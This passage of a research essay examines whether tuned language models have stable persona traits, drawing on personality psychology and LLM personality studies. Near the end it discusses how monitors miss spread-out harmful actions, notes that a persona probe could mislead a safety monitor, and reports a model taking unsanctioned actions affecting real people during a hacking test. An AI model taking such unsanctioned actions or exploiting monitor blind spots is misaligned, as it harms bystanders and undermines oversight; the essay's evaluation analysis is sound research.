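They suggest that the result may conflict with the persona selection model, since stories about humans provide no direct evidence of how an AI assistant behaves. The two are compatible if similar characters share representations of their traits, so that training one character also changes others like it. But personas would then overlap, whereas the mixture formula treats them as independent, and narrowing the Assistant could also narrow similar characters.

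Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a different kind of sharing. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to calculate how much the Assistant valued each task. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict these values. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the calculated values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

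An evil persona's preferences were weakly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (−0.15). A probe that captured only the Assistant's preferences should therefore have made predictions that correlated negatively with the evil persona's. Instead, the correlation was 0.24, which suggests that the two personas share some of their representation of preference. The sharing is far from complete, since the probe explained only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences. Steering had a much larger effect. Pushing one task up and the other down along the same direction moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas in Gemma.

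The direction seems to represent what the current speaker favours. On open-ended prompts, the same push made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably do so to the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues warn that a safety monitor trained on the Assistant could give wrong results for the same activations under another persona. They also found no clear sign of preferences that stayed constant across personas, which one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing all of them.

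### What a surviving direction proves

The evidence that persona representations survive tuning is strongest for individual traits. If a direction from a half-trained base model makes a finished assistant more sycophantic, tuning can't have erased everything the model uses to express sycophancy. This fits the view that tuning reweights what pretraining built, and is hard to reconcile with a literal "collapse" in which the model's other possible personas no longer exist.

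A persona combines several traits, though, so a model could keep its directions for malice, humour and rudeness but no longer be able to combine them into a convincing character, such as a ship's cook. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only traits. Their results also show that a direction can keep its label while its content changes. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, and the evil character became more sadistic as pretraining went on. That similarity is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still allows for large differences between the early and final directions.

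Steering also doesn't show how likely a persona is by default. Experimenters can increase the steering strength at will, so they may be able to bring out a persona whether its default share is 1% or one in a million. Models with these two shares would be very different for a user who can only type prompts.

Even a direction that successfully steers a model may not be the one the model itself uses. Later layers are unaffected by some of the information they receive, so different vectors can have the same effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that infinitely many vectors share the same effect when small changes to the activations have roughly proportional effects and later layers are unaffected by changes along at least one direction. Successful steering shows that the network responds to a vector, but researchers' label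 for that vector is still an interpretation.

A better test of whether personas survive tuning would have a base model and its tuned version write as the same few hundred characters, then compare their texts and activations. Third-person descriptions like those of Alex would work for the base model too, and Olmo 3's public checkpoints would allow the comparison after every stage of tuning.

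## How personality psychology separates traits from states

A trait, such as politeness, stays recognisable across occasions and situations, while a state is how someone behaves on one occasion. Having an internal direction for politeness doesn't make a network reliably polite, just as one polite remark doesn't make a person reliably polite. Psychologists can observe only states, because every act and questionnaire answer comes from a particular person in a particular situation. For much of the twentieth century, they disagreed about whether those states were evidence of traits at all.

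### The person-situation debate

Starting with Hartshorne and May's 1928 studies of schoolchildren, researchers expected that if personality was stable, people would rank in the same order on a trait from one situation to another. The most conscientious child in the classroom should also be among the most conscientious on the playground. They tested this with the cross-situational consistency coefficient, the correlation across people between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. Walter Mischel reviewed the field in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and later wrote that the book's conclusions were upsetting because they implied that researchers had spent years looking for stability in the wrong places.

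William Fleeson writes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that the correlations in Mischel's review were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. If talkativeness at a party correlates at 0.3 with talkativeness in a seminar, and both follow a normal distribution, the more talkative of two guests has about a 60% chance of also being the more talkative in the seminar, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

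Many psychologists concluded that traits did not exist. Those on the situation side of the debate held that the immediate situation mainly determines behaviour, so research should examine how people perceive situations and react to them. Those on the person side held that people act much the same most of the time, apart from sensible adjustments. The dispute also reached moral philosophy. *Character and Consistency* argues that human behaviour is so sensitive to situations that people often make mistakes when they use traits, including virtues such as courage and temperance, to predict or explain it.

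### What averaging does

In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that psychologists had been correlating behavior on single occasions, when many passing influences affect what a person does. Averages over many occasions should be far more stable. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports that Epstein showed that reliability increases with the number of occasions for several kinds of response.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from the start of the century, gives the size of the effect. Let r be the ICC, here the share of variance that lies between persons, and set the total variance to 1. People's long-run averages then have a variance of r, and their single acts vary around those averages with a variance of 1 − r. If the deviations are independent of each other, averaging k observations divides the second variance by k and leaves the first unchanged. The reliability of the average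 is the share of its variance that lies between persons:

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30, one observation has a reliability of 0.30. The mean of ten observations has a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81, so two such means for the same people should correlate at about 0.81.

| Observations averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
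|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last column can never exceed √0.30, or about 0.55, however long we observe someone, because averaging gives a better estimate of a person's typical behaviour but doesn't reduce how much single acts vary around it. At this ICC, and with normal distributions, someone whose average extraversion is higher than that of 84% of people will act less extraverted than the population average on about one occasion in four.

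The calculation overestimates reliability if a deviation on one occasion carries over to the next, as when a bad mood lasts from lunch until dinner. According to *On the Definition of Latent-State-Trait Models With Autoregressive Effects*, models without carry-over are often inappropriate when measurements follow each other closely. If each deviation correlates at 0.5 with the next, at 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, the mean of ten observations has a reliability of about 0.62 instead of 0.81, which is less than four independent observations would give.

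### Traits as distributions of states

Fleeson used experience sampling to measure both the variation and the averages in the same people. Participants carried a handheld device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rated from 1 to 7 how well each of five traits described their current behaviour: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each person's ratings formed a frequency distribution for each trait.

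Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) reports three such studies, each lasting two to three weeks. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. A person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as their emotions did. Yet people's averages were stable, correlating at around 0.9 from one week to another, which Fleeson ranks among the highest correlations in psychology.

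Mischel's 0.3 and Fleeson's 0.9 are consistent. If single observations correlate at 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the mean of 21 observations, which is three reports a day for a week. Fleeson concludes that both sides of the debate were right. Traits are poor predictors of what someone will do at a given moment but very good predictors of how they will act on average. They are also among the strongest predictors of outcomes such as marital satisfaction and lifespan.

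On this account, a trait is a person's whole distribution of states, not just the average. Two people may both average 4 for extraversion, but one stays between 3 and 5 while the other ranges from 1 to 7. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* points out that a questionnaire that asks each person for a single answer can miss this difference. Fleeson found that the width of a person's distribution is itself a stable characteristic.

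The participants rated themselves, however, so some of the stability may come from how each person sees themselves or uses the scale. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* reports that researchers still debate what averaged states capture, although there is wide support for the finding that these averages agree closely with ordinary trait questionnaires.

### Trait, state and error

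A person's measured behaviour can differ between two occasions because the person acted differently or because the measurement was inaccurate. The ICC treats both as variation within the person. Latent state-trait theory separates them, and *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised* (Steyer, Mayer and colleagues, 2015) defines the theory's terms using probability.

The state is the score one would expect from a certain person in a certain situation at a certain time. The trait is the score one would expect from that person at that time without knowing the situation. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* describes them as two averages for one person, the first within a situation and the second across situations. Because the definition refers to the person at a given time, a trait can change as the person does. An observation is then the sum of three parts:

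Y = ξ + ζ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, ζ is the occasion-specific part of the state, and ε is measurement error. The state is ξ + ζ. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, set out three coefficients, each a share of the total variance:

- consistency = Var(ξ) / Var(Y)
- occasion specificity = Var(ζ) / Var(Y)
- reliability = consistency + occasion specificity

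A questionnaire for lasting anxiety should have high consistency, and one for current anxiety should have high occasion specificity. *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures* (Bader, Columbus and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends judging state measures by their specificity instead of by standards meant for trait measures.

"Reliability" here means how accurately a score measures the state, whereas in the aggregation formula it meant how accurately a score measures the trait. To see how much this matters, suppose answers to an anxiety question have a trait variance of 3, an occasion-specific variance of 5 and an error variance of 2. A researcher could average the answers to ten equally good questions asked on one day, or to one question asked on each of ten days.

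| Measure | Trait | Occasion | Error | Consistency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one day | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Ten questions, one day | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| One question on each of ten days | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Ten questions asked on one day measure a person's anxiety that day almost perfectly, but measure their usual anxiety poorly. Even a thousand questions that day could not raise the consistency, the share of variance in scores that comes from the trait, above 0.375. Testing a language model many times in one conversation has the same problem.

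Researchers need at least two measures on each occasion to separate the effect of the occasion from measurement error. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) did not separate them in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, written in different communities, and had GPT-4o complete 26 psychological scales as if it were each post's author. Only 26% to 28% of the variance lay between users, and they attribute the rest to states. They argue that noise would have affected the scales less evenly, but the same model completed every scale and could have added similar noise to all of them. Their two ways of extracting information from the posts also agreed poorly on individual scales, with an average correlation of 0.06. Much of the variance they attribute to states is therefore probably error.

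### If-then profiles

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept that averaging behaviour across situations works, but object to what it discards. They compare it to studying only the climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is on average cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who had only these averages could not explain the changing weather in either city. Averaging can likewise hide a stable pattern in a person's behaviour, such as "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y".

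They looked for such patterns in data from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours per child. To decide which situations to compare, the researchers asked children and staff to describe other campers and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they chose five situations: a peer teases or provokes the child, a peer makes friendly contact, or an adult praises the child, warns the child, or imposes a time-out. Dividing situations by place would have been too crude, since a child can be both praised and teased in the dining hall.

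For each situation, the researchers scored each child's behaviour relative to that of the other children. This removed the situation's average effect, such as teasing making most children angrier than praise does. They then split each child's encounters into two samples and correlated the child's pattern across the five situations in one sample with the pattern in the other. If behaviour were only a general trait plus noise, these correlations should average zero.

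The stability of the children's profiles averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly, and this profile had a stability of 0.89. Another child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when a peer was friendly. The profiles for verbal aggression and compliance were about as stable when only the three unpleasant situations were included, so the children were not simply reacting to whether events were pleasant or unpleasant. However, the stabilities for whining and prosocial talk are weak, and a profile with five points is a coarse description of a child.

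If-then profiles may also explain why people feel more consistent than Mischel's correlations imply. Researchers repeatedly observed 63 Carleton College students in settings such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their profiles had an average stability near 0.5, compared with almost zero for students who considered themselves inconsistent.

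Defenders of averaging can reply that the profiles also depend on averaging. A child's score for "an adult gives a warning" combines responses to many warnings, and the response to a single warning would have been nearly as unpredictable as any other single act. Mischel and Shoda themselves call averaging across situations extremely useful for many purposes. Whether averaging does harm depends on the question. A camp director needs the average to know which children are most aggressive overall, but preventing the next outburst requires knowing what provokes each child.

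"Stable" can therefore mean that people keep their rank relative to one another, that their averages stay the same, or that their if-then profiles stay the same. In an invented example, researchers rate how talkative Ana and Ben are at parties and in seminars, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first year, Ana scores 6 at parties and 2 in seminars, while Ben scores 4 and 2.

| What happens by the second year | Ana | Ben | Rank order | Averages | If-then profiles |
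|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both talk more everywhere | 7, 3 | 5, 3 | Same | Higher | Same |
| Both swap their behaviour between settings | 2, 6 | 2, 4 | Same | Same | Reversed |
| Only Ben talks more everywhere | 6, 2 | 6, 4 | Reversed | Ben's higher | Same |

A correlation across people, such as Fleeson's 0.9, measures only whether people keep their relative positions. It would be just as high if everyone had become one point more extraverted. Fleeson also plotted each person's two weekly averages against each other and found them nearly identical, which is evidence that the averages themselves were stable.

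Latent state-trait theory counts a stable if-then profile as part of occasion specificity, because that coefficient covers both situations and the interaction between person and situation. Some of the variance labeled "state" may therefore be as characteristic of a person as their average. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) separates the shared response to a situation from the response specific to one person. In the anxiety example, if 2 of the 5 units of occasion variance came from stable profiles, someone who knew both the profile and the situation could account for half the total variance in single answers, compared with 30% from the trait alone.

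### Describing a trait and explaining it

A distribution of states is also limited because it describes how someone behaves but does not explain why. If "extraverted" means only that Ana often acts in an extraverted way, it is circular to say that she talks to strangers because she is extraverted. *Integrating Personality Structure, Personality Process, and Personality Development* argues that psychological processes produce patterns of behaviour and should be used to explain them.

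*Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) divides every trait into two parts. The descriptive part is the density distribution of states, and the explanatory part is the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those states. Mischel and Shoda had already listed such mechanisms, including how a person interprets a situation, what they expect to happen, what they feel, what they want and how they plan to get it. For example, a child who hears a warning as an insult will react differently from one who hears it as advice.

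The explanatory part matters most when circumstances change. Two employees may speak up equally often in meetings, one to win a promotion and the other because silence makes them uneasy. Their distributions of behavior look alike until the company announces who got the promotion, which gives only the first employee a reason to speak up less.

Fleeson's 2001 studies provide some evidence for such mechanisms, since people whose extraversion varied more also reacted more strongly to situational cues. But the studies don't show what produces this reactivity. Whole Trait Theory lists identifying the mechanisms behind the five broad traits as work that psychologists should do, so its reply to the charge of circularity is still partly a research plan.

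## Whether a tuned model has stable traits

Each of Fleeson's participants was the same person at Monday's meeting and Saturday's party, so it was clear whose states the ratings described. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others, and thousands may run at once. Before we can ask whether it has traits, we have to decide what counts as the person and what counts as an occasion.

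### What counts as the person

A trait of a deployed system may not be a trait of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The deployed system, which is what users meet, adds a system prompt, sampling settings and often software for planning and using tools. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-4o-mini and to two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, that ran on the same model. Placing the model in settings such as a restaurant or a workplace typically lowered its conscientiousness score by about 2 points, on a scale that goes up to 60. In AutoGen, the drop was nearly 20 points in several settings.

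A prompted persona can also play the part of the person, as it did when Xiao and colleagues compared several self-introductions by each simulated person. The ICC means something different in each case:

| "Person" | "Occasion" | What a high ICC would show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or deployed system | Conversation | Models differ from each other more than one model's conversations do |
| Prompted persona | Sample | The persona description matters more than chance |
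| One conversation | Reply | Replies in a conversation share something that other conversations lack |

If its weights and settings stay fixed, a model always produces the same probability distribution over replies to a given context. This resembles an if-then profile, but any computer program has that kind of stability. In Mischel and Shoda's study, the children's profiles held to some degree across many different warnings from adults. A model whose reaction depends on the exact wording of a warning does not have such a profile.

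Retesting a model after a month also differs from retesting a person, who has lived through that month. If the model's weights and the prompt are the same, the second test is just another sample. If the scores shift by more than sampling can explain, the developer has probably changed something.

### A test for sampled personas

A fixed mapping leaves open what happens within a conversation. The model's own replies might gradually narrow down the persona, as the chatbot's answers narrowed down the object in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. The first sentences would settle who is speaking, more or less by chance, and later replies would stay in character because those sentences are in the context. G. and Lindsey found that tuned models write less varied continuations of their own text, which gives some reason to expect this.

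Researchers could test whether a tuned model settles into a lasting state in each conversation by starting many conversations with the same opening and measuring several of the model's actions in each. If actions within a conversation resemble each other more than actions from separate conversations do, the model has probably sampled a state that lasts. Otherwise, each reply is drawn independently from the model's general tendencies.

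Suppose a patient persona gives patient replies 90% of the time, a curt persona gives them 10% of the time, and the persona never changes during a conversation.

| How the replies arise | Patient replies overall | ICC of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no persona | 50% | 0 |
| Two personas, equally common | 50% | 0.64 |
| The same two personas, 97% and 3% | 88% | 0.17 |

A study that collects one reply per conversation can't distinguish the first two rows. The last row shows that tuning could lower the ICC by making one persona rare, even if both personas stay as consistent as before. To check whether the rare persona still lasts, researchers would have to start some conversations with a curt reply and see whether later replies are also curt.

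A test for stable traits would have to use the same user messages in every conversation, because a user who reacts to the model's first reply can make the conversations diverge. It should also compare the model's behavior on different subjects. A model that twice prefers tea to coffee may only be repeating itself, but curtness about both a programming error and a bereavement is more like a persona.

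### The closest existing data

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Stable Personas*. They ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, in each of which one of seven tuned models talked with a neutral partner. The model either played a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms or had no assigned persona. After 6, 12 and 18 turns, it completed a symptom questionnaire about itself, and three observer models rated its symptoms from the transcript.

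| Source of variance | Self-report | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Conversation | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Turn | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Model and prompt format | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Residual | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The persona's share is so large partly because the researchers chose personas from opposite ends of the scale. For the within-conversation test, the relevant comparison is between the conversation's share and the residual. The conversation accounts for 68% of the two combined in the self-reports and 45% in the observer ratings, which would mean that conversations with the same setup differ in a lasting way.

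These figures are probably too high, because the analysis assumes that a change of model or prompt format shifts every persona's score by the same amount. In the researchers' other experiment, which used single narratives, describing symptoms with numerical ratings instead of words lowered the moderate persona's self-reported score from 21.1 to 15.1 but raised the high persona's from 28.2 to 30.1. Each conversation used only one persona, model and format, so the analysis counts these uneven shifts as differences between conversations.

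The differences that remain within a single set-up may be small, at least for some models. In the single-narrative experiment, the moderate persona's self-reports had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across all models and formats, but only 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Analysing each combination of persona, model and format separately would show more clearly how large these differences are. The observers also rated the whole transcript so far each time, so their later ratings partly covered the same text as their earlier ones.

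*CAPE* (2025) varied the order of the items in a personality questionnaire and found a hint that earlier answers affect later ones. Two older GPT models gave stable profiles whatever the order, as people do, but the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed, especially when all the items on a trait were grouped together. One explanation is that the first answer about a trait, such as extraversion, set the pattern for the answers that followed.

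### Repeated answers and low entropy

A model can give the same answer every time without having a trait. If one answer has a probability of 99%, 50 samples have a 61% chance of all being identical. Tuning often produces such low-entropy distributions, and the repeated answer may reflect a stereotype or a preference for a particular option.

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six tuned models play five patients from published case reports and complete a standard questionnaire 50 times for each description. For 30% of the combinations of question and set-up, the model gave the same score in every run. But the models overestimated severity by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 6.

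The real patients' scores ranged from 2.64 to 5.25, while Llama 3.3's simulated patients all scored between 5.33 and 5.52. Its answers were highly repeatable but differed little between patients. When four of the models played a healthy person, the scores were near the bottom of the scale, so the models weren't simply giving high answers whatever the role. They seem to have portrayed everyone with an eating disorder as a similarly severe case.

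Changing a detail of the prompt that shouldn't matter is a better test of whether a trait is stable than repeating the same prompt. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the answer options in a depression questionnaire and relabelled them to match. This lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model enough to change their severity categories, and slightly raised those of a Qwen model. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found that reversing the options on a standard Big Five questionnaire changed an average of 62% of answers across eight models, which are now old.

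Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, repeatedly gave personality tests to people and models. The models' scores fluctuated significantly more than people's, and their answers were inconsistent when the researchers reworded the questions. The researchers propose that a model's personality is "distributed", meaning that the input largely determines which traits appear.

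This result is partly compatible with the nearly identical answers in the study of simulated patients. A model can put nearly all its probability on one answer to a question and on a different answer to a paraphrase. Its answers will then look very stable when a researcher repeats the question but very unstable when the researcher rewords it. However, the 2025 study also found large fluctuations across repeated tests, which low entropy can't explain. Differences in models and sampling settings may account for them.

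Personality questionnaire scores are weak evidence of how a model will behave later. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work by Tosato and colleagues showing that scores shift with the conversation history, and warns that a personality that passes a questionnaire may not last through a long interaction.

### Effects of place, life events and scenario

Yu and colleagues measured each system's personality five times in neutral conditions and found little variation. All the systems scored low to moderate on neuroticism, with Claude Sonnet 4 lowest at 28. They then introduced six places and six life events. At a bar, some of Claude's scores rose by more than 7 points. After a divorce, its neuroticism rose by more than 14 points, and its conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12.

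The prompts told the models to consider the place or event, so some of these shifts show only that the models followed instructions. A model told that it has just divorced may reasonably answer as a divorced person would. The comparison with human data is also hard to trust, because the paper gives Claude an average divorce coefficient of 0.071, which is close to the human figure of 0.051 but difficult to reconcile with changes of more than 12 points.

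The scenarios in TRAIT, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, don't mention any change to the model. Lee and colleagues expanded 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones, and wrote five everyday scenarios for each. In one, a person who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends makes the walk less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answer options reflect a high level of the trait and two reflect a low level.

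If the models had a consistent preference for sociable hobbies, they should usually have chosen the same level in all five scenarios. They did so for only 13.9% of the extraversion descriptions and 11.7% of the agreeableness ones, compared with 61.2% for narcissism. In 51.9% of the agreeableness cases, the models split their choices three to two. We would see almost exactly this pattern if they had chosen the agreeable option independently in each scenario with 65% probability. Knowing the description that links the five scenarios may therefore do very little to help predict the models' choices.

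A sensible person would act differently in different scenarios, however, so some inconsistency reflects good judgment. TRAIT covers about 1,000 scenarios per trait, and the averages were precise enough to show clear differences between models, such as GPT-4 being significantly more agreeable than GPT-3.5. As with people, a model's average can be stable even if its individual choices are hard to predict.

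### Simulated people who change alike

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether simulated people respond to events in their own ways. The researchers created 100 personas that varied in gender, region and personality, and had 11 tuned models play each of them. A persona completed a Big Five questionnaire before and after reflecting on one of 11 life events, such as a promotion or a chronic illness.

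The changes exceeded retest noise. In extra checks on eight models, scores moved by 0.025 to 0.080 points on a five-point scale when nothing happened between the tests, and by 0.100 to 0.237 points after an event and reflection. Rewording the events gave largely the same pattern.

The direction of change was much less convincing. Research on people gives an expected direction for 27 combinations of event and trait. The typical response across models matched it in 14 and was the opposite in 13. For example, people tend to become less conscientious after retirement, but in every model, conscientiousness rose in most of the personas where it changed.

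The personas also changed too uniformly. Their changes after the same event typically had a standard deviation of 0.19 points, compared with the researchers' human benchmark of 0.5 to 0.8. This comparison is rough because human studies last months or years, during which people experience many other things. The models could portray different people, since the personas differed from each other by about 0.7 points before the event. But the personas seem to have lacked the different reactions that if-then profiles would require.

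After three turns on unrelated subjects, 63% to 85% of the clear changes still had the same direction. This could reflect a state that persists within a conversation, but the event was still in the context, so the model could also have been responding to it afresh each time. The within-conversation test avoids this problem by using the same opening for every conversation, so only the model's own replies can create a difference.

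### The Chameleon dataset

In a Reddit study that produced a dataset called Chameleon, Harry and colleagues attributed about 74% of the variance in users' psychological profiles to differences within each person and the other 26% to differences between people. In a later paper, Harry and Feng corrected for a statistical bias and found that the between-person share was only about 1%.

A correction this large is unsurprising with only three posts per user. Even if the users did not differ at all, chance would give their averages a variance about one-third as large as the variance within users. Dividing that third by the sum of the two variances gives 25%, close to the uncorrected share of 26%. It is hard to believe that real people differ so little, given how stable Fleeson's averages were, so noise in the scoring is again the more likely explanation.

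Harry and colleagues also claimed that language models are "state-blind". They gave three tuned models 127 questions, each with one of six psychological profiles or none. Adding any profile changed the answers, and all six changed them by about the same amount. The researchers concluded that an anxious user and a confident one would receive essentially the same response.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion well. Two answers can be equally far from a third and still be very different from each other. The model was also prompted to respond as the person in the profile, so the experiment couldn't show how an assistant would treat an anxious user. And Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered differently for different profiles. When asked whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, its distressed character worried about overthinking, while its sceptical one laughed and rejected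 the idea. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B gave similarly structured answers for every profile, which is better evidence of insensitivity to the profile.

Harry and Feng then simulated the Reddit users with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the prompt described a person's traits but not the context, 91% of the variance lay between the simulated people. Naming the context lowered that share only to 80%. The first figure mostly shows that the model gives similar answers to similar prompts. The second is more informative because each simulated person behaved almost the same way even when the context changed.

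They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed persona can't reproduce a real person's individual reactions to different contexts. The key assumption is that whoever writes the persona has no information about those reactions, so the result follows almost directly from it. A fixed persona can still have an if-then profile of its own. For example, a simulated nurse could always be calm with patients and short with managers, even if no real nurse behaves that way.

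### Self-report and behaviour

Except for TRAIT and parts of the ADHD and Chameleon studies, all this evidence comes from questionnaires that models fill in about themselves or a character. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such self-reports predict behaviour.

Their study also includes a rare comparison of matched base and tuned models. They collected 27 answers to each question for six pairs with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination. After tuning, the variability of self-reports was 40% lower for the Big Five traits and 45% lower for self-regulation. The reduction might mean that tuned models have a more stable persona, that they are less sensitive to the prompt or that their answers have lower entropy. The answers of a base model that can't follow the questionnaire format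 will also vary widely, whatever its persona.

The researchers then gave 12 tuned models behavioural tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Another task tested whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model, at 82%, was the only one clearly above chance.

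This part of the study is weaker than it sounds. In human studies, researchers test whether people who score higher than others also behave differently from them. Much of this analysis instead compared repeated runs of the same model, whose scores differ mainly because of the prompt, the temperature and chance. This is a bit like testing whether one person gambles more on days when their questionnaire score is a tenth of a point higher. A model could have a strong, stable tendency to take risks and still show no such correlation.

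The persona experiment avoids this problem by deliberately creating a large difference. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether they gave in to the user. Similarly, models given a persona with high self-regulation reported more self-control, but their risk-taking didn't reliably change.

Other studies found similar gaps. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, changes in questionnaire scores after a life event hardly predicted changes in the personas' choices in ten concrete scenarios, with correlations from 0.003 to 0.105. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that models without a persona rated themselves 14.7 out of 36 on average on the ADHD questionnaire, while observers who read their narratives gave them 2.2. When models played the high-symptom persona, their self-reports held steady during the conversation,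 but the observers' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The persona description was still in the prompt each time the models completed the questionnaire, which may be the only reason their scores held steady.

Self-reports and scenario choices give different results on how tuning affects openness. Tuned models described themselves as more open than base models did in Han and colleagues' study, but made less open choices in Lee and colleagues' scenarios. The two studies mostly used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Both found that tuning makes models more agreeable.

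### Trait, state or distribution

The trait account explains why averages over many scenarios differ reliably between models, and why tuning moves some of those averages in a consistent direction. It does not easily explain the effects of wording and option order, which should hardly matter to a real disposition. The state account better explains those effects and the shifts after life events. But nobody has yet shown that a tuned model samples a state at the start of a conversation and then keeps it.

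Fleeson's distribution account can accommodate both kinds of evidence. A tuned model may have a reproducible average and spread even though a single reply reveals little about either. The difficulty is deciding which contexts to include. Fleeson could use the situations of his participants' daily lives, but a model has no comparable set because its situations depend on who uses it. The same weights may produce patient replies on average in a homework app and curt ones in a programming tool. A claim about a model's traits is therefore incomplete without a description of the contexts behind the average.

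The most important missing data are matched comparisons of base and tuned models that sample several replies per conversation and separate the variance between conversations from the variance within them. Studies of output diversity, such as the one by Karouzos and colleagues, draw one answer per conversation, so they can't distinguish a model that changes persona between conversations from one that varies from reply to reply. Questionnaires can't supply these data, because base models handle them badly and tuned models' answers are weak evidence of how they behave.

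Researchers could give Olmo 3's base model and each tuned checkpoint the same transcript openings and fixed user messages, then rate how patient or blunt each reply is. If tuning mainly selects a persona, differences between conversations should account for a large share of the variation in ratings (a high ICC) in the base model and a smaller share after tuning, but a tuned model that starts out curt should tend to stay curt. If tuning has damaged the model's ability to sustain other personas, the curtness should fade within a few replies, even when nothing in the user's messages discourages it.

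## How safety evaluations should measure a variable model

Nobody yet knows whether a tuned model samples a state at the start of a conversation and keeps it, but developers still have to decide whether the model is safe to release. They rely partly on safety evaluations, in which testers put the model in risky situations and usually report a single rate of harmful behavior. If each reply expresses a state drawn from a distribution, that rate estimates only the average across states, and models with the same average can pose very different risks.

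### One failure rate, several patterns

If an agent takes 100 actions in every conversation and 1% of its actions overall are harmful, the share of conversations containing harm depends on how those actions are distributed. If they occur independently, a conversation avoids them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of conversations contain at least one. If instead every action is harmful in one conversation out of a hundred and none are in the rest, only 1% of conversations contain any.

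| Where the harmful actions occur | ICC of conversations | Conversations with at least one | Average number in those conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, independently | 0 | 63% | 1.6 |
| In 10% of conversations, at a rate of 10% | 0.09 | 10% | 10 |
| In 1% of conversations, at a rate of 100% | 1 | 1% | 100 |

In the middle row, a small amount of clustering (an intraclass correlation of 0.09) cuts the share of affected conversations from 63% to 10%.

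Which pattern is worst depends on the harm. If a single action, such as deleting a company's records, can do all the damage, the pattern in the first row is by far the most dangerous. It is also the hardest to monitor, because a monitor that detects one in ten harmful actions would catch nearly every conversation that is bad throughout, but only about 15% of the affected conversations in the first row.

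The same behaviour can produce very different rates depending on whether an evaluation counts runs or actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If every run had contained 200 actions and each bad run only one unsanctioned action, the rate per action would have been about 0.1%. Both figures would be correct, but the rate per run is much closer to what a bystander would want to know.

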